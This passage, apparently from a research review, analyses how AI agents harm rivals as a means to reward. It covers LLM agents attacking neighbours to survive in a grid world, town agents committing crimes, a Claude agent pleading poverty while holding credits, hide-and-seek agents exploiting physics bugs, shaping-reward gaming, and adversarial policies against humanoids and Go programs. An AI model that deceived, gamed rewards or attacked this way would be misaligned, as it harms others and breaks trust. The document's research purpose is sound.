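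N_tagged × [min(c, s) − min(c, s/2)]

apples. If s is at least 2c, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can and the bracket is zero. If s is less than c, the bracket is s/2, which is everything the rival would have taken. For example, with c = 0.2 and s = 0.1, putting the rival out for 50 steps is worth 2.5 apples. If it takes ten steps to line up the shots, the agent gives up only half an apple to do so.

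The agents behaved much as this predicts. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful and removals were short. The differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it. The measure includes misses, so an agent that fires constantly and misses would count as very aggressive despite doing its rival little harm.

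Varying N_tagged, which sets how long a hit removes a rival, comes close to the test for harm as a means. A shorter removal makes each hit less harmful and leaves every action available, and agents trained with short removals used the beam less. It is not an exact match because the experimenters trained new agents for each setting instead of holding one policy fixed.

Agents that gave more weight to future reward were also more aggressive. Hitting a rival takes time now and brings apples later, so an agent that discounts the future steeply has little reason to shoot. But where apples were very plentiful, even the agents that discounted less did not learn to attack.

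Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in the same paper. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and each earns more if both are nearby at the capture. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples hardly depends on the other player, whereas hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, and hunting together takes skill. On this account, a larger network makes an agent better at whatever is profitable but hard to learn, which in Gathering was shooting.

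Leibo and colleagues also matched policies trained in plentiful worlds against policies trained in scarce ones. Each learner treated its rival as part of the environment. In most of the settings where the interests of the individual and the pair conflicted, the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma in which aggression was the betrayal. Aggressive pairs took turns knocking each other out, so each agent had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time.

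### Language models on a grid

The agents in PolyWorld and Gathering started with no knowledge of killing or hurting. Large language models, by contrast, have learned from human writing, including a great deal about murder, sharing and the rules against stealing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested what such models do when energy runs short by putting them in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources.

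The grid measured 30 by 30 cells. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and gained 50 when it reached a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. At each step the program described the agent's surroundings in text, and the model wrote its thoughts and next action. The instructions contained no goal and no request to survive.

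These agents did not train on the simulation, and their weights stayed fixed while it ran. In Gathering, by contrast, a shot that led to more apples changed the network and made later shots more likely. Here a successful attack could influence later behaviour only through the text the model received, which included its notes from the previous three steps. If an attack brings energy, harm is still a means to that energy. But the explanation for why the model attacks has to come from its earlier training and the prompt, because no energy gain ever shaped its policy.

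In the harshest experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour at the start would roughly double that. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared. In the "game" version, the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

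| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" version | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Five of the eight models never attacked, although an attack would have extended their lives. Training an agent to survive as long as possible in this grid would have rewarded attacking, though nobody ran that comparison. Before one attack, the attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." According to the paper's abstract, the strongest models had attack rates above 80 percent, but only GPT-4o reached that level, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the individual scores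 are mainly of historical interest.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less often when a sentence added to the prompt described the situation as a game. The result is at least as good evidence that the model was continuing the kind of story its prompt set up, and a story about a starving agent with a neighbour differs from one about a player in a simulation. The added sentence changed nothing about energy, food or death, so a policy that had learned from those quantities would have had no reason to respond to it.

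The prompt also told every agent that "You can attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and the form that the model filled in at each step had a line for naming a victim. The experimenters saw similar behaviour with milder wordings, such as "attack" without "kill", but all the versions they describe still offered the attack as an option. The experiment therefore shows which models will attack under pressure when offered the option, but not whether a model would think of attacking unprompted.

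The samples are also small. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages fit six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's drop therefore means it attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

### The simulated towns of 2026

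A larger experiment with language models received far more attention. The company Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and let ten agents live in it for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports on five such towns with the same rules and the same ten characters. In four of them a single model controlled every agent, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Agents acted through more than 120 software tools, including tools for talking, voting, writing blog posts, punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire. Again, the models were prompted and did not train on the outcome, and the town is not a physics simulation.

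The survivor numbers below come from that paper. The crime totals, which count punches, thefts and arson, come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model in the town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 352 |

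(The paper's own breakdown of the mixed town adds up to only 237 crimes.)

Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's town ended "with 183 crimes committed and extinction" within four days. Both parts are true, but the wording suggests that the agents killed each other, which the rules did not allow. According to Akkil and colleagues, an agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the town. Crime and death were only loosely related across the towns in the table. The town with the most crimes lost nobody, and the GPT-5-mini town died out with almost no crime because its agents failed to maintain their energy. Crime could have contributed indirectly, since agents needed credits to recharge and a thief could take them. But Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the released material in *Guardrails Between Agents*, and they interpret the original logs as showing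 deaths from energy loss, not crime.

The agents did commit violence within the simulation, and the prompts contributed to it. The prompts described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, but they also instructed each agent to maintain a level of "Influence" and listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance on when to use it than a ban. One character, Anchor, was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their own version with a later Grok model, Anchor committed about 90 percent of the crimes in one set of runs.

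The prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because all five towns had the same ones and the Claude agents committed no crimes. However, Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the credit records and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent pleaded poverty while holding unspent credits, the most of any town. Counts of punches and fires do not include this kind of harm. The team also warns against ranking the models by these results. It ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcome, but published the figures from one run of each.

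The mixed town offers some evidence of how much other agents affect an agent's behaviour. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 recorded crimes. One of them, Flora, twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and twice burned down the town library. Kade responded by making a threat and stealing from Flora twice. In the all-Claude town, the same character had committed no offences in 1,826 actions. Since the model's weights were the same in both towns, the difference must come from what happened around Kade, or from chance.

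Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues also attribute this fall to the restraining influence of more law-abiding neighbours. However, the three Grok agents in the mixed town played a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Gemini played Anchor, the character instructed to pick fights, so the Grok agents' average no longer included that role. Some of the fall may be due to this change in roles. Running the mixed town again with the roles swapped between the models would show how much.

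## Hide-and-seek: removing the tools opponents need

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, unlike the language models in Emergence AI's towns, started with random movements and learned from little more than a reward for hiding or finding. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained them in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, and described the results in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Over hundreds of millions of games, each team learned to use objects against the other, sometimes by exploiting faults in the simulated world.

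### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena contains two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated. Each agent is a sphere that can push itself along the ground, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

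A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40 percent), the seekers can't move and neither team earns anything. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite, so the game is zero-sum except for a penalty of −10 for any agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square.

The reward doesn't directly depend on boxes or ramps, so agents learn to use them only if doing so affects who sees whom later. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away counts for about 83 percent as much as an immediate one. A hider that moves a box at the start of the preparation phase can therefore get most of the credit for the views it blocks once the seekers are free.

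The agents trained by self-play, so whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder opponent. In the main runs, a single network controlled both teams, though each agent acted on its own observations.

### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues identified six stages of strategy and counter-strategy and tracked them over three training runs. The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played when each stage appeared. The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which places the fifth stage at almost 390 million games, slightly later than the paper does.

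| Stage | What the agents do | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
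| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building | 458 million |

These counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say their default model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence.

The seekers needed 75 million games to learn to counter the forts, while the hiders needed only 10 million to counter the ramps. The hiders may have learned faster because they could already drag and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. They never fully stopped the seekers from surfing, and their reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues attribute this to a lack of time, since one or two hiders often couldn't lock every box before the seekers started moving. Teams of two locked 25 percent more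 boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

The agents' progress depended on the scale of training. According to OpenAI's post, runs that used a quarter of the default batch size or less did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allowed. If the researchers had trained only at that scale, they might have concluded that hiders build forts and leave the seekers' ramps alone.

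### Riding on a box

In the real world, a person standing on a crate can't slide it steadily across the floor by pushing on it. If they push the crate forwards, it pushes them backwards with equal force, and the two forces cancel. To move the crate, they have to step off and push against the ground.

MuJoCo can simulate this correctly, but OpenAI's agents didn't move by pushing against the ground. Their movement action applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the floor. If an agent stood on a box and grabbed it, the two moved as one object. With an agent of mass m, a box of mass M and a friction force f between the box and the floor, their acceleration was

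a = (F − f) / (m + M).

The box slid whenever the force applied to it was larger than the friction. This is a flaw in the environment, because the designers gave the agents a way of moving on the assumption that they would be on the ground.

The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, so the seekers couldn't move them but could still walk up them. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box and ride the box to the fort.

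It is hard to say whether the designers wanted this. They had thought ramp defence would be the last stage, but Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team found box surfing exciting. The paper includes surfing as one of six stages, all of which the abstract presents as evidence of what competition can produce. In the paper's closing discussion, however, the team lists surfing among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment and calls for research on building environments without "these unwanted behaviors". The team let training continue with the flaw in place, and only the hiders countered it.

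### Running away behind a wall

An earlier exploit made the game pointless. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever. This kept the wall between the hider and the pursuing seekers. To see past it, a seeker would have had to catch up with a hider that had a 96-step head start and unlimited room to run.

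In this account the hiders always won. But according to OpenAI's own caption, reproduced by the technology news site Packt Hub, hiders would "in rare cases" learn to take a box and run endlessly if there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The caption was published with the experiment, so it is probably the better guide to how often this happened. The difference between a wall and a box matters less, since an elongated box can serve as a wall.

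The fix changed both the environment, by adding walls around the arena, and the reward, by adding the penalty of 10. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the penalty was a backup in case agents got through the walls. But Baker and colleagues list exterior walls among the features they varied between games, so some games may have had no walls, and in those only the penalty would have kept the agents in.

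The size of the penalty makes sense only if the agent incurs it repeatedly. A hider scores 2 points more per step when hidden than when seen, so a successful escape could gain it as much as 288 points over the 144 scored steps. Losing 10 points once would hardly discourage that, but losing 10 at every step outside would be five times what the hider could gain there.

The fix stopped hiders from running away forever, but they could still use a box as a moving shield inside the boundary. When Baker and colleagues simplified the game by removing the walls and pitting one hider against one seeker, the hiders in two of the test settings ran around with boxes in front of them and never went on to build forts.

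### Two ways to take away a ramp

Hiders found a second way to keep ramps from the seekers. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues quote the team's description of this as an abuse of MuJoCo's contact physics, and the news site Inverse also reported that hiders could push ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

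None of these accounts explains the fault in detail. The engine's method of keeping objects apart probably failed under the force of the hider's push. A simulated wall typically pushes out whatever has sunk into it, like the floor under Cheney's soft robots. When a hider pushes a ramp into a corner, the ramp touches two walls, and the correcting forces may not be enough to keep it inside. Once most of the ramp is beyond the wall, the same forces can push it the rest of the way out.

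The designers were happy for hiders to lock ramps away. They had given the agents the ability to lock objects, and according to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages didn't surprise them. They did not want hiders to delete ramps by pushing them through a solid wall, but they objected because this broke the physics, not because it hurt the seekers. Both tactics leave the seekers without a ramp beside the fort. Deletion leaves them worse off because a seeker can climb a locked ramp to get onto a box, but can't climb one that is outside the arena. If the hiders had deleted both ramps in every game, the seekers could not have started surfing.

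Seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to the OpenAI captions that Packt Hub reproduced. A ramp can turn forward motion into upward motion without any bug, but an agent that leaves it at speed v should rise no more than v²/2g above that point, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A higher jump would mean that the engine was adding energy, as it did for some of the evolved creatures that Lehman and colleagues describe. The caption gives no heights, so it is unclear whether the engine was at fault or the designers had overlooked a legitimate jump.

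Baker and colleagues don't report a fix for either ramp exploit in the main arena. In a simpler arena with one fixed room in a corner, they penalised agents for taking objects out of the arena and made ramps impossible to lock. The hiders then learned to keep the ramp from the seekers by dragging it into the room with them and blocking the doorways with boxes.

### Harm in a zero-sum game

The reward function directly rewards the hiders for the points the seekers lose. Losing the use of a ramp harms the seekers differently, by limiting what they can do, and the reward function has no term for this. The hiders earn nothing when they lock a ramp during the preparation phase, and benefit only if this keeps the seekers from seeing them later.

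One of the paper's experiments comes close to the prevention test for harm as a means. Baker and colleagues placed agents trained with two ramps in games with three or four, without further training. The hiders could still do everything they had learned, but the seekers were more likely to have a ramp left. The hiders' reward fell, which the researchers attribute to the extra ramps the hiders had to secure. The fall was gradual, and adding extra boxes also lowered the reward slightly, so some of the effect may have come from the unfamiliar number of objects.

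Another variant suggests that hiders can benefit from removing ramps even when the seekers don't lose what the hiders gain. The team put five food pellets in the middle of the arena and gave the hiders an extra point per step for each pellet they were close to and could see, as long as no seeker could see any hider. The seekers didn't lose these points. The amount the hiders ate stopped rising when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again as the hiders got better at ramp defence. The hiders still received the original hide-and-seek reward, so this doesn't show that they would have learned to remove ramps for food alone.

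### Walling in the seekers

The hiders attacked their opponents most directly in a game where they had to protect food. The walled arena held three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and 50 food pellets. For each pellet a seeker collected, the seekers gained 3 points and the hiders lost 3. The seekers couldn't move for the first 100 of 200 steps, and the hiders couldn't move for the last 60.

Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion time steps of training, the hiders instead learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box once the others were clear. They also learned to use two boxes for the wall so the seekers couldn't break out.

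The rules made trapping the seekers a good strategy. The hiders couldn't guard the food during the last 60 steps, so they needed a barrier that would hold without them. A fort around two seekers in a corner takes far fewer boxes than one around food spread over the middle of the arena. The designers had also prevented the seekers from moving themselves, but others could still move them. Trapping the seekers protected the food, so it met the game's stated objective, but it didn't serve the researchers' purpose of getting agents to build large structures.

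The team tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that went too close to the outer walls. Originally, the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, to keep hiders near the food. When the team removed it, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the team applied it throughout the game, learning took twice as long, but the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers into the corner with a long box. The penalty depended on the hiders' positions and not on what happened to the seekers, so the hiders could avoid it by pushing from a distance.

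### What later experiments reproduced

The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for training agents on thousands of processors. Its team used the same environment, network design and learning settings as OpenAI. The agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster than in the original. They also reached it in an arena twice the size, with the same preparation time to find the objects. Other training systems the team tried could not handle the amount of data required. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both projects.

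*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports the same progression in a small arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method often started games from positions where the agents still had a lot to learn, such as with a hider already near the box, and needed half as much data as ordinary self-play. Both replications describe four stages, ending with ramp defence. They are good evidence that hiders learn to take ramps away, but they provide no evidence for the two later stages, which took the original agents more than three times as many games to reach.

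*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), a smaller project, changed too much to test the original result. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out ramps. They also rewarded hiders for blocking a door or window, whereas OpenAI's hiders had to discover that a barrier was useful. The agents learned to chase and to build shelters. The researchers say shelter building took 2.3 million steps, compared with OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counts games of 240 steps each.

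*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent experiment, replaced trial-and-error training with a pretrained model. One hider prepared the arena, and then one seeker took its turn. Both saw only generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed their attempts and wrote notes for the next round. Hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to get over the walls by round 10. In one game, a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

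That is about 50 games, compared with 100 million in 2019, but *AgentGarten* warns against treating the difference as a measure of learning efficiency. The newer agents already had general knowledge of ramps and walls from pretraining and may also have learned from published accounts of the original experiment.

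## Humanoid contests: winning by making the opponent fail

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents beat their opponents by taking away ramps and building walls. An earlier set of OpenAI contests took place in almost empty arenas, without ramps or boxes. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues created these contests in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018) to show that simple rules can produce complicated skills. Gleave and colleagues later trained new opponents against the same agents and found that one could win while lying on the ground.

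### Four games

The contests run in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek. Each agent controls either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight. It receives measurements of its own joints and its opponent's position and joint angles.

| Game | Aim | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side before the opponent | Winner 1000, loser −1000; both −1000 if neither arrives |
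| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | Runner 1000 or −1000; blocker 1000 if it stops the runner and is standing, 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen, −1000 if it fails |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Winner 1000, loser −1000; both −1000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper | Winner 1000, loser −1000; up to 1000 extra for a successful keeper that touches the ball and stays standing |

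An untrained humanoid falls over almost immediately, so it would hardly ever win and would learn nothing from these rewards. Bansal and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. At step t the agent received

r = αs + (1 − α)R,

where s is a shaping reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, and R is the contest reward, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training.

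When the team left the shaping reward in place throughout training, the agents gamed it. Sumo wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, which increased their shaping reward, and did little else. Goalkeepers learned to stand but not to save, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents that had trained mostly on the contest reward clearly beat them.

The agents trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, and they learned a lot of rough play that no shaping reward had described. In sumo, where the aim was to knock the opponent down, humanoids did so with their heads. Blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. In Run to Goal, a race whose rules don't mention contact, ants used their legs to topple opponents. This was a means to winning, since a fallen opponent can't reach its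 goal first.

Bansal and colleagues also found that, after very long training, agents did well against the kind of opponent they had trained against but worse against opponents from other training runs. Training several policies together in a pool helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

### A blocker that never stood up

Gleave and colleagues looked for this weakness deliberately. They froze the policies that Bansal's team had released and trained new opponents to beat them. Each frozen policy, or victim, became part of the new opponent's environment, so the researchers could use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for its faults. The new opponent could play against the victim any number of times but had no access to the internals of the victim's network.

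The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each new opponent trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The team repeated the training five times for each victim and tested the best of the five opponents over 1,000 games.

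In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker never stood up. It dropped into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over before reaching the line. The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. The new goalkeepers in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and most of them did better than the normal goalkeepers.

Blockers that applied no force to their joints or moved at random each won less than 1 percent of games, so lying down isn't enough to win. The new blocker must have learned particular positions and movements that made this runner fail. These comparisons were less informative in Kick and Defend, where inert and random goalkeepers won 30 to 50 percent of games against some kickers, probably because those kickers often missed anyway.

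The new blocker also benefited from a change in the rules. Bansal and colleagues paid nothing to a blocker that stopped the runner but ended the game on the ground, whereas Gleave and colleagues describe the blocker as winning whenever the runner fails to cross. Under the original rewards, the new blocker would have averaged

0.86 × 0 + 0.14 × (−1000) = −140.

Under the original reward, a normal blocker that won 47 percent of games could have averaged as much as −60 if it was standing at the end of every win, so that reward might not have favoured lying down. But the runner's failure doesn't depend on how the blocker is scored. The runner's reward was the same under both sets of rules, and it had trained for hundreds of millions of steps to cross the line.

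### A runner that could not see its opponent

To find out how the new blocker won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with fixed values, so the runner's inputs always showed the blocker in a typical starting position. The table gives the percentage of games that each blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that could not see it |
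|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| New | 86 | 1 |

Hiding the blocker changed only the runner's inputs. The two bodies were unchanged and could still collide, and both blockers followed the same policies. With the new blocker hidden, the runner crossed the line in 99 percent of games. If that blocker had been winning by getting in the way, the runner would have run into it at least as often without seeing it. The normal blocker, which does try to stop the runner physically, won more often when hidden, as expected against an opponent that can't dodge.

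Gleave and colleagues report that the runner fell without the blocker ever touching it. This rules out the one other explanation the test left open, that seeing the new blocker drew the runner into a collision, so the blocker was winning because of what the runner perceived.

This intervention is close to the prevention test for harm as a means. It protected the victim from confusion, let the blocker do everything it had learned, and reduced the blocker's wins from 86 percent to 1 percent. The figures come from a single runner, the only one Bansal's team had released for this game, but Gleave and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other games.

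The position of the opponent's limbs can make the runner fall because the runner has no separate system for balance. One network takes in all the measurements, including the opponent's joint angles, and computes the forces for the runner's joints. During training, the opponent's measurements came from blockers that were trying to stand and fight, so the network never learned to keep the runner balanced when they were very different.

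Gleave and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the network activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activity was in other games. The activity was least probable against the new opponents, but it was only slightly more probable against opponents that moved at random, which seldom won outside Kick and Defend. Unfamiliar inputs alone are therefore not enough to make a victim fail. The victim's weakness was much like a bug in a physics engine, in that training the new opponent found the inputs that triggered it.

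Gleave and colleagues answer the objection that any specialist should be able to beat a frozen agent by pointing out that these victims had trained by self-play, which is supposed to make them robust. That expectation rests on the idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. If the runner and the normal blocker had reached an equilibrium in this win-or-lose game, no other blocker could have won more than 47 percent of games against that runner. The new blocker won 86 percent, so they had not. Self-play had prepared the runner for the opponents it met in training, but not for every possible opponent.

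### Kneeling in the sumo ring

A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so it can't use the blocker's strategy. The new wrestler instead knelt in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the new wrestlers won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues had changed a rule here too. Under Bansal's rules, if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, the game was a tie and both players lost 1000 points. The new rules counted such a fall as a win for the wrestler still standing. The team doesn't report how many of the falls happened before contact, so it is unclear how well kneeling would have worked under the original rules.

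The attack was much less successful when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies instead of humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker had fewer inputs to manipulate, since an ant's position takes 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could explain some of the difference.

A later experiment separates the two explanations better. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used a two-player game called Simple Push, in which one agent tries to keep the other away from a target. At first they could not train an opponent that exploited the victim. They then let the agents send each other signals that had no effect on movement or reward. The attack worked with 50 or more possible signals but not with fewer than 25. The ideal response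 would have been to ignore the signals. Neither body had changed, so the extra inputs must have made the victim easier to exploit.

### Retraining the victims

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the opponent that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the new blocker's win rate fell to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Another runner, trained against both blockers, resisted the new one about as well and lost less skill against the normal one. The normal blocker still won 57 percent of games, roughly ten points more than against the original runner.

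Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. This produced new blockers that won at least as often as the first one had, and that also beat the original runner. They too lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently protected the runners from confusion, so the new blockers had to use contact instead. The team found this somewhat encouraging, because tripping is at least a physical way of blocking someone.

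Czempin and Gleave suspected that retraining had failed because each victim met too few kinds of attacker. They trained agents against populations of up to 80 opponents in Laser Tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating victims from ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating a victim that had trained with 80 opponents.

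The defence took a lot of computation, because each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent it helped protect. It also only delayed the attackers, and those that kept training eventually beat the protected victims on average. Attackers of self-play victims instead got worse with further training, probably because their training was unstable. In Simple Push, two opponents gave as much protection as 16, and attackers then needed at least as much training as the victim had received. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents required may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows. They did not test the humanoids, whose bodies allow far more variety than either game.

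A defence can also make an agent worse at its normal job. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work by Kuutti and colleagues on simulated self-driving cars, in which attackers learned to cause collisions even when limited to collisions the victim could have prevented. Kuutti's team retrained the victims against several attackers at once, but also penalised the victims for straying too far from their original driving. A policy designed for attackers might drive badly in ordinary traffic, where most other drivers are not attackers.

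The same kind of weakness exists in much stronger agents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at a setting strong enough to beat any human. Amateur players could beat the attacking program, so it wasn't winning by playing good Go. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack still had the central weakness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a similar attack on a frozen agent for the card game Legends of Code and Magic won about 90 percent of games. Neither game involves physics, so the problem isn't limited to simulated bodies. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes a defence that it describes as provable.

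### Defences on real humanoids

Training against an attacker has worked on a real humanoid, though the attacker was not a second robot. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker in simulation to alter a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. Each intervention reduced the attacker's reward, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable, such as the approach to a staircase. Training alternated between the attacker and the robot's policy.

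The team then tested the policy on a Unitree G1 robot without the attacker. It climbed stairs in 85 percent of 20 attempts, compared with 45 percent for a policy trained with random disturbances. On slopes the figures were 90 and 55 percent. In simulation, the attacker cut the success rate of the policy trained with random disturbances from 94 percent to zero, while the policy trained against an attacker still succeeded 96 percent of the time.

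These are large improvements in handling stairs, slopes and faulty signals. They are weaker evidence about how the policy would handle hostile opponents, because Zhang and colleagues don't describe training a new attacker against the finished policy, the test that Gleave's retrained runners failed.

Another approach limits the movements available to the fighters. *RoboStriker* (2026) trained humanoids to box by self-play, restricting them to movements that a network had first learned from examples of boxing. Without this restriction, the robots' movements collapsed before they could develop any tactics. The learned policies also ran on real robots. If both boxers have this restriction, neither should be able to win by twisting into strange positions on the floor, but an opponent built by someone else may not have it.

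### An adversary that treated two learners differently

Training against an adversary can also fail because the adversary games its own reward. An adversary rewarded whenever a learner fails can simply make the task impossible. In a maze, for example, it can wall off the goal, which leaves the learner with nothing to learn.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called PAIRED that was meant to prevent this. It rewards the adversary for the learner's *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the learner's score. An impossible maze produces no regret, because even the best policy would fail in it.

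The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses a proxy. It trains a second learner, the *antagonist*, alongside the *protagonist*, the learner that the designers want to improve. If U(π, θ) is the score of policy π in environment θ, the adversary's reward is

U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ).

The adversary and the antagonist both gain when this gap widens. They therefore do best with an environment that the antagonist can handle but the protagonist can't yet, which also helps the protagonist learn. Protagonists trained this way solved a difficult hand-made labyrinth in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for their failure.

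Dharna and colleagues describe the failure in a robotics experiment where the adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints as it moved. The adversary appeared to tell the two learners apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The policies did not learn to cope with disturbances, as the experiment had intended.

The regret proxy assumes that both learners face the same conditions. In the mazes they did, because the adversary finished each maze before either learner entered it. In the robotics task, the adversary could create conditions θ_A for the antagonist and θ_P for the protagonist. Its reward then had two parts:

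[U(antagonist, θ_A) − U(antagonist, θ_P)] + [U(antagonist, θ_P) − U(protagonist, θ_P)].

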